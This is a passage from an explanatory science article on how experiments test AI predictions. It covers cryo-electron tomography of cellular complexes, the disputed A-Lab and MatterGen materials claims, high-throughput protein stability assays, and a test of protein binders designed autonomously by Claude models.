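The researchers discarded nearly all the candidates for the two smallest complexes in the table. The search for Rubisco produced about 240,000 candidates, of which 14,000 contributed to the final map. The search for nucleosomes produced 224,000, of which 24,000 contributed. Many of the discarded Rubisco candidates looked real when the researchers inspected them, so the number kept can't be used as a count of the complexes present. This dataset can therefore be used to check claims about the structure of nucleosomes in the cell, but mostly not yet claims about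 their number or spacing.

Kelley and colleagues chose well-known complexes to test the data, so they were not checking a new prediction. Their comparisons with purified structures could still have revealed differences, and one did. Clathrin looked much like the purified mammalian version, but ATP synthase contained a long helix that was absent from an earlier structure of the purified complex from a related alga.

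Other laboratories can use the collection to test claims its makers never considered. Capper and Chen (2025), in *Structural dynamics of mitochondrial ATP synthase in Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, used public tomograms of the alga to study how ATP synthase turns. Test-tube experiments had suggested that the rotation of the enzyme's central stalk is coupled to the state of its head. Capper and Chen didn't detect this coupling inside mitochondria, but a weak coupling might be hard to see at their resolution of 6.7 Å.

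### Respirasomes in the cell

A mitochondrion supplies energy through a chain of large protein complexes in its folded inner membrane. Complexes I, III and IV pass electrons along and pump protons across the membrane, and ATP synthase uses the returning protons to make ATP. Biochemists had often found complexes I, III and IV stuck together in assemblies called respirasomes. But they typically extracted these from the membrane with detergents, which can remove lipids and rearrange the proteins.

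One remedy is to leave the complexes in their membranes, as researchers did with pig mitochondria in *High-resolution in situ structures of mammalian respiratory supercomplexes*. They still had to take the mitochondria out of the cell. Waltz, Righetto and colleagues used tomograms from the alga collection to examine respirasomes in intact cells in *In-cell architecture of the mitochondrial respiratory chain* (2025).

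The analysis began with two separate searches, one using complex I as the template and the other complex III. After averaging and sorting, both searches led to the same assembly, with all three kinds of complex in fixed positions. This is good evidence that respirasomes exist in the cell, because neither template contained the assembly. If complex I usually drifted alone, its neighbours would have been in a different place in each copy and blurred away in the average.

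The final map used 14,494 copies of the assembly and reached a resolution of 5.4 Å. It showed two copies of complex I, four of complex III and six of complex IV. Waltz and colleagues also purified the assembly from the same alga and obtained a much sharper structure, at 2.8 Å, but it had only one copy of complex I, two of complex III and two of complex IV. The purified version was half of the natural assembly, minus one copy of complex IV, so the sharper structure alone would have given the wrong composition. The missing copy has few direct contacts with the other proteins and was probably lost when the detergent removed the lipids around it.

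The tomograms also showed that respirasomes sat mostly on the flat parts of the folds and ATP synthase on the curved tips. Waltz and colleagues found no free complex I or III, but they conclude only that the free forms may be uncommon. The algae they studied were grown in similar conditions, and cells with different energy needs might build different respirasomes.

Biochemists had already claimed that respirasomes exist, and cryo-electron tomography could have contradicted them. It also revealed the exact composition of respirasomes in the alga, a discovery whose usefulness didn't depend on anyone having predicted it.

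The study provides less evidence about what respirasomes are for. One theory is that they speed up respiration by passing electron carriers directly from one complex to the next. A small protein called cytochrome c carries electrons from complex III to complex IV, and the map showed it attached to both. Within one respirasome, the two kinds of binding site are about 175 Å apart on average, while the gap to the respirasomes on the facing membrane is only about 150 Å. Waltz and colleagues therefore think cytochrome c probably moves freely between respirasomes. They inferred this from the distances, since images of a frozen cell can't show electrons moving.

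### Counting the states of a folding machine

GroEL is a barrel-shaped complex that helps other proteins fold in bacteria. It has a chamber at each end, and a smaller complex, GroES, can close either chamber like a lid. Test-tube experiments had found barrels with one lid and barrels with two. Biochemists disagreed about which form folds proteins, and some reports suggested that GroEL switches entirely to the two-lid form when it has proteins to fold.

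Wagner, Carvajal and colleagues (2024), in *Visualizing chaperonin function in situ by cryo-electron tomography*, counted the forms of the chaperonin GroEL inside *E. coli* under four conditions. In one, they made the bacteria produce large amounts of MetK, a protein that depends on GroEL to fold. In another, the bacteria produced too much GroEL for the available lids.

| Condition | One lid | Two lids | No lid |
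|---|---|---|---|
| Normal growth at 37 °C | 60% | 40% | Not detected |
| Large amounts of MetK | 55% | 45% | Not detected |
| Two hours at 46 °C | 70% | 30% | Not detected |
| Surplus GroEL | 10% | 0% | 90% |

The idea of a complete switch was wrong, because most barrels still had one lid even with MetK in more than half of the chambers. The bacteria with surplus GroEL had no two-lid barrels but grew about as well as normal ones, so the one-lid form must be enough for the cell's needs.

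The accuracy of a count from template matching depends on how well the software can find the molecules, as the nucleosomes showed. GroEL is easier to find because it is large, at about 800 kDa, and has a distinctive shape, but Wagner and colleagues also checked the total by mass spectrometry, which identifies proteins from the masses of their fragments. Both methods gave about one GroEL for every 23 ribosomes in normal growth and about one for every 10 after heating. They work on different principles, so they are unlikely to share an error.

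The last row of the table provides another check. Failing to find a molecule by cryo-ET is usually weak evidence that it is absent, because the search might have missed it. In this case, the same search easily found barrels without lids when they were plentiful, so Wagner and colleagues could estimate that such barrels make up less than 5% of the total in normal cells.

At 10 to 12 Å, the maps of GroEL in cells could distinguish its lids and show whether a chamber held something compact, but not what it was. The researchers therefore purified GroEL with the protein MetK inside and solved the structure by cryo-EM at 3.7 Å. The folded MetK sat in the same place as the compact object seen in the cells. The researchers concluded that proteins fold inside the chamber before GroEL releases them.

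The competing claims about GroEL came from earlier biochemistry, not from AI. Cryo-ET can distinguish well between claims like these because the possible answers differ in something visible at 10 Å, such as a lid, and the molecule is common enough to count.

### AlphaFold's parts in the nuclear pore

Researchers did use AI predictions for the nuclear pore, a much larger structure that controls traffic in and out of the cell nucleus. It has a mass of about 120,000 kDa and contains around 1,000 protein molecules of some 30 kinds. Before AlphaFold, the best model of the human pore included 16 of these kinds and covered 46% of the pore's scaffold. Mosalaganti and colleagues predicted the proteins' structures with AlphaFold and a similar program, RoseTTAFold, and fitted them into cryo-ET maps. Their 2022 model included 25 kinds and covered more than 90% of the scaffold.

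The best maps here, at about 12 Å, came from nuclear membranes isolated from cells. The maps of pores inside intact cells were based on 53 pores from one cell line and even fewer from another, and their resolution was just 45 to 54 Å. They still showed that the central ring was almost 30% wider in cells than in the isolated membranes, so a model based only on the sharper maps would have got the ring's width in cells wrong.

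Individual helices aren't visible at 12 Å, so the maps could show whether a predicted protein had a suitable overall shape and where it might go, but not whether AlphaFold had folded the chain correctly. For most of the pore, the predictions helped researchers interpret the maps, which tested the predictions only loosely. To check the folds, Mosalaganti et al. mostly used other experiments, including crystal structures that colleagues had not yet released. Comparing the predictions with those structures was closer to a blind test, and they agreed well.

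The maps provided a harder test of a few predictions. Nobody knew the structure of two pore proteins, ALADIN and NDC1, or of the pair they form. AlphaFold predicted the pair's structure without using the map. When the researchers used software to try the predicted structure throughout the map, it fitted clearly in two places. Those were the only places where density crossed the membrane, as NDC1 is expected to do. The fit could have failed, and some combinations of proteins they tried did not produce a model that agreed with the other data.

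The most convincing test involved NUP210, which earlier work had suggested forms a ring around the outside of the pore. Eight copies of the protein's predicted shape fitted the ring in each of the pore's eight segments. The researchers then deleted the NUP210 gene and imaged the pores of the altered cells. The ring was gone, and the rest of the scaffold looked unchanged. The images had a resolution of only about 50 Å and came from 43 pores, but that was enough to show whether a whole ring was present. The experiment confirmed which protein forms the ring, but not the number of copies or the details of the predicted shape.

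None of the four studies is a blind test like those CASP runs. In a similar contest for cryo-ET, predictors could name the partners of a complex and its location in the cell before anyone had looked. Large open collections could supply the tomograms if the organisers withheld some of them.

### Lasers for smaller proteins

Proteins are faint in an electron microscope because they absorb hardly any electrons. They slightly shift the phase of the electron wave, and a camera can't record phase directly. Microscopists usually turn some of that shift into contrast by putting the image a little out of focus, but small proteins remain hard to see.

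A phase plate increases contrast by changing the phase of the electrons that passed straight through the sample relative to those it scattered. Earlier phase plates were unstable and lost fine detail. The newest kind uses a laser beam, which bounces almost 10,000 times between two mirrors until it is intense enough to affect the electrons crossing it.

Petrov, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Laser phase plate improves structure determination of small proteins by cryo-EM*, installed a laser phase plate in a modern microscope and obtained better resolution for small purified proteins. According to Biohub's *Microscope Breakthrough Will Open Unprecedented View into Our Cells* (2026), the gain was large for haemoglobin, which at about 64 kDa is near the lower limit of current microscopes. It was very small for aldolase, which is more than twice as heavy and already fairly easy to image. Biohub,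 a research organisation that funded the work, has also built a version with two crossed lasers, each needing about half the power.

Cryo-EM could in theory work for proteins as small as 17 kDa, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Ultra Intense Laser Sharpens Electron Microscopy*, but in practice even 50 kDa is difficult. *Cryo-EM* notes a few successes with smaller molecules, including a 32 kDa piece of haemoglobin, but proteins under 50 kDa account for less than 2% of deposited maps.

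All of these figures are for purified proteins. In a cell, crowding and the missing wedge make small molecules even harder to image, and the smallest complex that Kelley and colleagues averaged was 200 kDa. In June 2026, Biohub's researchers hoped to start collecting tomography data with their laser by the end of the year. Better contrast should help the software find smaller molecules and determine their orientation, but the demonstrations so far don't show how small a protein the software could find in a cell.

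### What remains out of reach

Biohub reports an estimate that more than 90% of the proteins in human cells are too small for cryo-EM to capture clearly. This somewhat overstates the problem, because many small proteins, such as the histones in a nucleosome, work as parts of large complexes. Researchers can also attach a fluorescent label to a protein and locate it roughly with a light microscope before they make the tomogram.

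Even so, many of AlphaFold's predictions about complexes concern just two proteins. A typical human protein is around 45 kDa, so a pair is about 90 kDa, less than half the mass of a nucleosome. For most such pairs, cryo-ET cannot yet check whether they exist in the cell unless they are part of a larger structure.

Some large complexes are also too rare to resolve. Waltz and colleagues saw an unknown lightbulb-shaped complex on the outer membrane of the alga's mitochondria about once per tomogram. They could not get a clear average, partly because they had too few copies. Collecting 20,000 copies at that rate would take 20,000 good tomograms of mitochondria, or about 460 overnight sessions at the pace of Kelley and colleagues.

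## What happened when an automated laboratory judged its own materials?

Unlike the molecules in a frozen cell, a predicted crystal may never have existed, so somebody has to make it before an instrument can measure it. In 2023 a laboratory in Berkeley, California, automated both steps. Robots made the powders, and software decided from X-ray measurements whether each one contained the predicted material. Chemists soon disputed most of the results.

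### Predicting a stable crystal

A crystal is stable if its atoms can't reach a lower energy by rearranging themselves into other compounds. Researchers usually compute the energies with density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, and subtract:

decomposition energy = energy of the compound − energy of the best competing mixture

Suppose a new oxide of two metals has an energy of −2.50 electronvolts per atom, and the same atoms arranged as two simpler oxides have −2.45. The new oxide is lower by 50 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom, so it counts as stable. If somebody later finds a competing mixture at −2.52, the oxide is 20 meV per atom too high and no longer counts as stable. A prediction of stability therefore depends on which competitors the comparison includes. The lowest energies, plotted against composition, form a boundary called the convex hull.

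In November 2023, Google DeepMind published results from GNoME, which combined neural networks with DFT to search for stable crystals. It reported 2.2 million structures below the hull known at the time and listed almost 400,000 of them as stable. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the lists and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful.

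Their main objection concerned compositional disorder, in which two similar elements share one kind of position in a crystal at random. Many real crystals have this disorder, and those whose proportions can vary in this way are called solid solutions. DFT calculations normally put a whole atom of one element in each position and describe the crystal at absolute zero. In a furnace, random mixing lowers the free energy. For equal numbers of two metals at 1,000 °C, ideal mixing lowers it by about 76 meV per metal atom, enough to outweigh many of the small energy differences that favour an ordered arrangement. GNoME's list therefore contains many crystals in which nearly identical metals, such as terbium and samarium, occupy separate positions that they would probably share in reality.

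Ordering the atoms usually makes a crystal less symmetrical, and the effect is visible in GNoME's list. Its four most common symmetry types all lack a centre of symmetry and make up about a third of the entries. In the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), an archive of mostly experimental structures, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre, and it accounts for about 1%.

Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random from the list and found that each matched a known structure, usually a more symmetrical one. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than about three-quarters of the entries had such a match, the chance of finding ten out of ten would be less than one in twenty. An entry can match a known structure and still have a new composition, and one of the ten impressed them for that reason. To assess usefulness, they counted the entries that contain highly radioactive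 elements such as actinium and plutonium, and found more than 41,000, about 11% of the list.

### The A-Lab's loop

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory was built to make predicted materials quickly. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe its first campaign, which lasted 17 days.

The researchers took targets from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals, and checked their stability against DeepMind's data. Each target had to be within 10 meV per atom of the hull and stable in air. These filters left 146 candidates, from which the researchers chose those with readily available ingredients.

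For each target, software trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes and a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and scanned it in an X-ray instrument for eight minutes. A neural network identified the crystalline substances, or phases, in the product, and a second program estimated their amounts. If the target made up more than half of the product, the A-Lab stopped trying recipes for it. Otherwise, it used the phases it had identified to choose another recipe.

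The search for CaFe₂P₂O₉ shows how this could work well. The first recipes, at 1,100 °C, gave glassy samples with little of the target. At 800 °C the same ingredients formed two phosphates that would release only 8 meV per atom in turning into the target, too little to drive the reaction. The software tried other combinations, and one formed a different intermediate that would release 77 meV per atom in forming the target. At 1,000 °C that recipe produced the target with a 75% yield.

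Each of these decisions depended on the software identifying the phases correctly. If it mistook a known compound for the target, it would report a success and stop searching.

### What a powder pattern contains

The A-Lab identified its products by powder X-ray diffraction. Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly only at angles that satisfy Bragg's law:

wavelength = 2 × distance between layers × sin θ

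θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. A powder contains grains in every orientation, so the instrument records a single curve with peaks at certain angles. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. Much of the three-dimensional information is lost, and different structures can give the same curve.

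Researchers interpret the curve using Rietveld refinement. They start with a list of phases that might be present and calculate the pattern these would produce. Software then adjusts the amounts, the sizes of the repeating units, the widths of the peaks and other values until the calculated curve is as close as possible to the measured one. The method can show how well a proposed set of phases fits, but it doesn't search for a better set.

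The usual measure of misfit is R<sub>wp</sub>. Szymanski and colleagues trained the A-Lab's refinement program on eight patterns from samples of one compound to reduce R<sub>wp</sub> in as few steps as possible, then tested the program on three simple mixtures. A low R<sub>wp</sub> can still hide a decisive error, because the data may lack a small peak that the predicted structure requires, and this may barely change R<sub>wp</sub>.

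### Two metals with almost the same number of electrons

One oxide has the structure of table salt, with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. The Materials Project predicts an ordered version, Mg₃NiO₄, in which nickel atoms sit at the corners of a cube and magnesium atoms at the centres of its faces. In the disordered version, each metal position has a one-in-four chance of holding nickel.

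The ordered version has some extra peaks, the first at about 21° on the instrument's scale. In that peak, the waves scattered by different atoms partly cancel, leaving only the difference between nickel and magnesium. In the strongest peak, near 43°, the waves from all the atoms add up. Atoms scatter X-rays roughly in proportion to their number of electrons, which is 12 for magnesium, 28 for nickel and 8 for oxygen. The strength of a peak goes with the square of the total, so the extra peak compares with the strongest one as follows:

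(28 − 12)² ÷ (28 + 3×12 + 4×8)² = 256 ÷ 9,216 = 2.8%

Replace magnesium with manganese, which has 25 electrons, and nickel with iron, which has 26:

(26 − 25)² ÷ (26 + 3×25 + 4×8)² = 1 ÷ 17,689 = 0.006%

This calculation leaves out angle effects that make the first peak several times stronger, but even with them included, an eight-minute scan would not show the manganese–iron peak. Ordered and disordered samples would both match the prediction for an ordered sample, so the test can barely distinguish them.

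The test does work for magnesium and nickel. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, point out that the peak at 21° is missing from the A-Lab's data for Mg₃NiO₄. The repeating unit measured 4.203 Å, which is between magnesium oxide (4.214 Å) and nickel oxide (4.172 Å) and about what a mixture with a quarter nickel should measure. So the powder seems to have had the intended composition, but it belonged to a series of solid solutions that chemists have studied for many years.

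### From 41 successes to 36

The paper first appeared in November 2023 under the title *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. It reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 targets, or 71%. The researchers made two more by regrinding or reheating samples themselves.

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, quickly raised objections on the social network X. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the leaders of the A-Lab, replied in December with more data. Chemistry World (2024) reports that Ceder had "no doubt" that a human could refine the patterns better, but he said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

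Palgrave then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others to go through all 43 materials. In the analysis they published in March 2024, Leeman and colleagues concluded that none of the materials was new. They found at least one problem in 35 of the 36 syntheses in which the target was supposed to be the main product:

| Problem | Syntheses affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits very poorly | 18 |
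| The structure used in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence that the atoms are ordered, and a disordered version is known | 24 |
| The compound had already been reported | 3 |

Their estimate that two-thirds of the successes were probably known disordered compounds comes from the third row. Five of the A-Lab's materials, for example, were oxides of lead, antimony and another metal. Chemists had described disordered versions of them in the 1980s, and the family is related to Naples yellow, a pigment known in ancient Egypt.

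In some cases the data contradicted the predicted order. The ordered version of an oxide of zinc, nickel and antimony should have a very strong peak at 17.9°, but the sample did not show it. In other cases the data were inconclusive. For an oxide of magnesium, copper and vanadium, the main sign of order would have been a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

The researchers published an *Author Correction* in January 2026, a date given by Dairaghi, in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. They had re-analysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked the work. They removed one target because the training data had included it by mistake, which left 40 successes out of 57. They upheld 36 of these and called four inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone. They also wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, and not necessarily new to science.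 The title now refers to "inorganic materials". (The 36 upheld successes are not the same set as the 36 in the table above, which excludes samples with less of the target and includes the two that needed human help.)

### What is settled and what is not

The claim that the A-Lab discovered dozens of materials unknown to science has not held up. The corrected paper acknowledges that many of the target compositions, or closely related ones, had been reported before. The A-Lab team and its critics agree that the automated analysis was worse than a skilled person's.

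The two groups still disagree about what counts as making a target. Szymanski and colleagues accept a partly disordered version, because the computed databases can't represent atoms that share a position. Leeman and colleagues reject this, since order affects magnetism, electrical conduction and catalysis. They argue that a prediction of an ordered crystal has not come true if the furnace yields a known disordered one.

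In their re-analysis, Szymanski and colleagues found that they could fit the pattern for each of the 36 successes satisfactorily only by including the target. This was a better test than the original one because they considered other explanations. But if a disordered version counts as the target, passing the test doesn't show that the atoms are ordered or that the material differs from a known solid solution.

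The two sides also differ on what some samples contained. Leeman and colleagues attributed the pattern of one powder, which was supposed to be Ba₂ZrSnO₆, to two leftover ingredients and two known compounds. One of those compounds was a solid solution, the disordered version of the target. It could satisfy the A-Lab's definition of the target, but it made up only 21% of the sample, below the lab's 50% threshold.

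The critics were at a disadvantage in judging the quality of the fits because they reconstructed the measurements from published graphs and didn't know the instrument's settings. They did not claim their fits were definitive. Szymanski and colleagues had the original data, but they were checking their own result. A sensible reading is that the A-Lab often made something with roughly the right structure, but that the evidence it made the exact crystal predicted is usually weak.

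The A-Lab's results were still informative. It reported failure for 17 targets, so its X-ray test did not pass everything. Three of those failures probably came from errors in the computed energies, which is useful for database maintainers to know. Leeman and colleagues also accept that three targets were correctly made, including CaFe₂P₂O₉, although the evidence for the other two was poor. Other laboratories had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. DeepMind's researchers trained on a 2021 copy of the ICSD, and they count a prediction as successful if a laboratory later finds the material. That seems fair because such a discovery is close to a blind test, though the A-Lab cannot claim to have made these three materials first.

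### Instruments that could decide

Several kinds of measurement could resolve the disputed cases:

| Measurement | What it could add | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Longer or wider powder scan | Weak peaks, and peaks below 10° | Takes longer for each sample |
| Elemental analysis | Which elements are present, and how much of each | Doesn't show whether atoms are ordered |
| Single-crystal X-ray diffraction | Peaks that overlap in a powder pattern | Somebody has to grow a suitable crystal |
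| Electron diffraction | The structure of one tiny grain in a mixture | Neighbouring elements still look similar |
| Synchrotron X-ray diffraction | Sharper peaks, and a choice of wavelength | Requires time at a large facility |
| Neutron diffraction | Contrast between many neighbouring elements | Requires time at a large facility |

Neutrons would help most with pairs like manganese and iron, because neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei with a strength that doesn't follow the number of electrons. Iron and manganese scatter neutrons with opposite signs. In the example above, the first ordering peak would be more than a third as strong as the reference peak near 43° with neutrons, compared with 0.006% as strong with X-rays. At a synchrotron, researchers can tune the X-rays close to a wavelength that one of the metals absorbs, which changes how strongly that metal scatters.

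None of these methods was new in 2023. Physicists developed neutron diffraction in the 1940s, and Hugo Rietveld devised his refinement method for neutron data in the 1960s. Leeman and colleagues cite an earlier neutron study of phosphates that contain nickel with either zinc or cobalt. It found that nickel was slightly more likely to occupy the smaller of two positions, so a material can be partly ordered.

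Szymanski and colleagues had already used elemental analysis to find out why one synthesis failed. With an electron microscope, they measured a ratio of phosphorus to metals of 0.37 in the product, instead of the expected 0.66. The same technique could have shown whether the calcium in several supposed calcium phosphates had entered the crystal. Leeman and colleagues could not tell without it, because the calculated diffraction pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of a known phosphate whose only metal is nickel. In a mixed powder, the analysis would have to examine separate grains, since an average over the sample could mislead.

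So most of these claims could have been checked with existing instruments, though more slowly. Eight-minute scans let the A-Lab run 353 experiments in 17 days, and nobody could have arranged neutron measurements at that pace. But only the few dozen materials it reported as made needed the stronger test, and it produced several grams of each, which is usually plenty for neutron diffraction.

The A-Lab is still running, at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026). It is installing a furnace that tracks reactions as they happen. The furnace should help researchers explain why a recipe works, but it won't by itself let them distinguish neighbouring elements in the finished crystal.

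### Software that reports more than one answer

Members of the A-Lab's team have since written software to address the ambiguity that caused much of the trouble. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches through combinations of known phases, tests the promising ones by Rietveld refinement and reports every combination that fits well. If a chemist hopes to have made a single new solid solution, the program can show whether a mixture of two known compounds would also explain the pattern.

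They first tested it on 20 mixtures of known powders. From eight-minute scans, Dara identified every mixture correctly, and Jade, a widely used commercial program, identified 18. From two-minute scans the scores were 18 and 16. The second test used 20 products of real reactions, where nobody knew the true composition. The researchers counted how often each method accounted for all the peaks:

| Method | Patterns with every peak explained, out of 20 |
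|---|---|
| Human expert | 16 |
| Dara | 15 |
| Jade | 7 |

Dara's score is close to the expert's, but the expert had seen Dara's suggestions, so the two scores weren't independent. Explaining every peak is also only a proxy for identifying the right phases, as the A-Lab dispute showed.

One reaction combined manganese and chromium oxides, whose metals have 25 and 24 electrons. Dara found two known compounds with different compositions that fitted the pattern about equally well. The measured size of the repeating unit lay between theirs, which suggested a solid solution with equal amounts of the two metals, as in the starting mixture. An eight-minute scan gives Dara the same information as it gave the A-Lab's first program, but Dara lets a chemist see that the pattern has several explanations and choose a further measurement. Fei and colleagues designed Dara so that elemental analysis could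 be added later.

### MatterGen's test compound

A similar dispute followed the January 2025 announcement of MatterGen, a Microsoft program that generates new crystal structures with requested properties. It uses the same general approach as AI image generators. To test it, the researchers made one of its suggestions, TaCr₂O₆. The product was disordered, with tantalum and chromium sharing the same positions in the crystal in a ratio of one to two, and the researchers presented it as a new compound.

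Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the material belongs to a series of solid solutions known since the early 1970s. A version with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium was already in MatterGen's training data. The two crystals have the same structure, and their repeating units differ by at most 0.6% in any direction. They looked different on paper partly because their discoverers described the same atomic positions from different starting points.

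X-rays distinguish tantalum from chromium easily, since tantalum has 73 electrons and chromium 24, so both sides agree that the product was disordered. They disagree about how much of each metal it contained. Juelsholt refitted Microsoft's data and found 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, which is closer to the known compound than to the target. Microsoft had, in effect, assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. Juelsholt's fit also matched the data better and gave 10% leftover chromium oxide instead of 2%.

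Juelsholt would not call the material new even if its composition had been exactly as predicted, because anyone can name an unreported ratio within a known series. A particular ratio can still matter if it improves the material's properties. MatterGen's compound was meant to resist compression, but its measured stiffness was 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the known version with equal amounts of the two metals.

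One failed example can't show how often MatterGen repeats known materials. Juelsholt looked for other cases among its published predictions and found only a group of iron oxides. Microsoft's researchers had already described these as probable ordered versions of disordered crystals. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025) compared four generative methods with simpler ones. Swapping elements in known crystals was better at producing new stable materials, though many of these closely resembled known ones. The generative methods were better at proposing new structural frameworks.

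The composition of Microsoft's sample is still uncertain. Juelsholt had to guess a correction for the X-ray instrument and accepts that the new figure may also be wrong. He suggests measuring the sample again on a well-described instrument. Analyzing the elements in individual grains would be an independent check, because it could measure the main compound separately from the leftover chromium oxide.

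## Which protein predictions needed faster tests, and which still lack an instrument?

The A-Lab reported only a few dozen successes, so slower, stronger tests were feasible. Protein predictions are often far more numerous. A protein of 60 amino acids has 1,140 possible single substitutions, 19 at each position, and an AI model can quickly predict the effect of every one. Biochemists could already measure such effects, but usually one purified protein at a time. Testing these predictions at scale required higher throughput rather than finer resolution. Predictions about how proteins move are harder to test because no instrument directly records everything the models predict.

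### Hundreds of thousands of stabilities in a week

Protein molecules constantly fold and unfold. A protein's folding stability depends on the ratio of folded to unfolded copies, which biochemists express as an energy in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol):

ΔG = RT × ln(folded ÷ unfolded)

At room temperature, RT (the gas constant times temperature) is about 0.59 kcal/mol, so a protein with 99 folded copies for every unfolded one has a stability of 2.7 kcal/mol. Each additional kcal/mol multiplies the ratio of folded to unfolded copies by about 5.4. Mutations that lower stability can cause disease.

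*Mega-scale experimental analysis of protein folding stability in biology and design* (Tsuboyama, Dauparas and colleagues, 2023) introduced cDNA display proteolysis, a fast way to measure protein stability. The method relies on proteases, enzymes that usually cut unfolded proteins much faster than folded ones.

The researchers start with a pool of synthetic DNA in which each molecule encodes one test protein. They make the proteins without living cells, keeping each one attached to a DNA copy of its gene. They then expose the proteins to different concentrations of protease, stop the reaction, and pull the proteins out by a tag at the end opposite the DNA. If the protease has cut a protein, the tag is no longer connected to the DNA, so the DNA isn't pulled out. The researchers sequence the DNA they recover to identify and count the proteins that survived.

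To convert survival into stability, they also need to know how easily the protease would cut each protein in its unfolded form. They estimate this with a model fitted to 64,238 scrambled sequences that probably don't fold. A protein might need 100 times as much protease as its unfolded form to be cut at the same rate. If the protease can't cut the folded form, that protein must be unfolded about 1% of the time, which gives the 2.7 kcal/mol above.

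One experiment takes a week and can test up to 900,000 sequences. The reagents cost about $2,000, not counting DNA synthesis and sequencing. From 1.8 million measurements, Tsuboyama and colleagues kept about 776,000 stability values, covering the single-substitution variants of 331 natural and 148 designed domains.

The researchers compared their results with published measurements of purified samples for 1,188 variants of ten proteins, and the correlation was above 0.75 for every protein. They also ran the experiment with two proteases that cut at different amino acids, and within a typical domain the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.94. That figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because they had discarded domains for which the proteases disagreed. The domains are also small, at 40 to 72 amino acids, and the method underestimates stability if a protease can cut a protein that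 is still partly folded.

Stability measurements can even help settle a dispute about structure. In part of a human protein called HSJ1a, three amino acids stabilised one another, and replacing any one of them greatly weakened the link between the other two. They are too far apart to do this in the deposited NMR structure, but AlphaFold's most confident prediction placed them together. The experiment recorded no atom positions, yet it favoured AlphaFold's model over the deposited one. (AlphaFold didn't always predict the contact, though. The result depended on which extra amino acids the researchers included at the ends.)

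### How well do models predict the effects of mutations?

Tsuboyama and colleagues' experiment is a form of deep mutational scanning. In such a scan, researchers make all the single-mutation variants of a protein, put the pool through a selection, and sequence the DNA before and after to see which variants became rarer. The selection might be digestion by a protease, binding to another molecule, or the growth of cells that need the protein.

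The property a scan selects for determines which claims it can test. In 104 natural domains, about 9% of positions were sensitive to mutation according to the evolutionary record but unimportant for stability. Many of these positions probably matter for the protein's function, such as binding DNA, so a mutation there could destroy that function and still pass a stability test. Researchers can combine assays to separate such effects. *The allosteric landscape of the Src kinase*, for example, used a separate protease assay to check its estimates of how mutations change the enzyme's folding energy.

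The stability data were soon used both to test AI models and to train them. *Aligning protein-generative models to experimental fitness with ProteinDPO* reports results for ESM-IF1, a model that proposes sequences for a given protein backbone. Before training on stability data, the model's predictions for each protein had an average correlation of 0.55 with the measured changes in stability. After training on Tsuboyama and colleagues' data, the correlation rose to 0.72 or 0.73 on proteins held out of training. Given one stabilising and one destabilising mutation, the trained model ranked them correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 74% before.

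A correlation of 0.72 accounts for about half of the variation between mutations. Measurements from the two proteases agreed much more closely, so most of the remaining error probably comes from the model rather than the assay.

If researchers choose test mutations at random, a model can train on a thousand variants of a domain and then be tested on only a few more variants of the same domain. *LoMuS*, which describes another stability predictor, therefore keeps whole domains out of the training data. Combinations of mutations are harder to predict than single mutations. On other benchmarks, the predictor in *DDGemb* reached a correlation of 0.68 for single mutations and 0.59 for multiple ones.

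### Testing more than a thousand designed binders

Another kind of prediction is that a newly designed protein will bind a chosen target. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a large test of such predictions by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Staff chose 16 targets and wrote a 16,000-word protocol that covered tools and selection criteria but didn't specify where on a target to bind. In campaigns of 24 or 48 hours, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview chose the binding sites, ran open-source design programs, and ranked 30 designs per target.

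The campaigns and a small supplementary order produced 1,440 designs. One target, the mature form of the protein GDF-8, clumped during the tests and gave no usable results. Excluding its 120 designs leaves 1,320 against 15 targets.

Two contract laboratories, which make and measure samples for customers, tested the designs without knowing which model had produced them or how it had ranked them. Both relied mainly on surface plasmon resonance, which detects molecules attaching to a thin metal film by measuring changes in the light it reflects. Adaptyv Bio, in Lausanne, made the designs without cells, fixed them to a sensor and washed the target over them at five concentrations. Twist Bioscience, in California, made nearly all the same designs in human cells, fused to part of an antibody, and used six concentrations. Twist also checked whether the designs for five targets stuck to an unrelated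 protein.

The laboratories agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. They would have agreed on about 62% by chance, because most designs didn't bind. Anthropic wrote its rule for combining the results after seeing them, which is a weakness, but the rule made little difference to the total. Adaptyv alone found 336 binders, and the combined count was 354.

Claude produced binders against 14 of the 15 targets, and 27% of its designs bound. When the models worked on many targets at once, the hit rates were 22.6% for Opus 4.8 and 26.7% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview reached 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time, with 2.8 times the computing budget per target.

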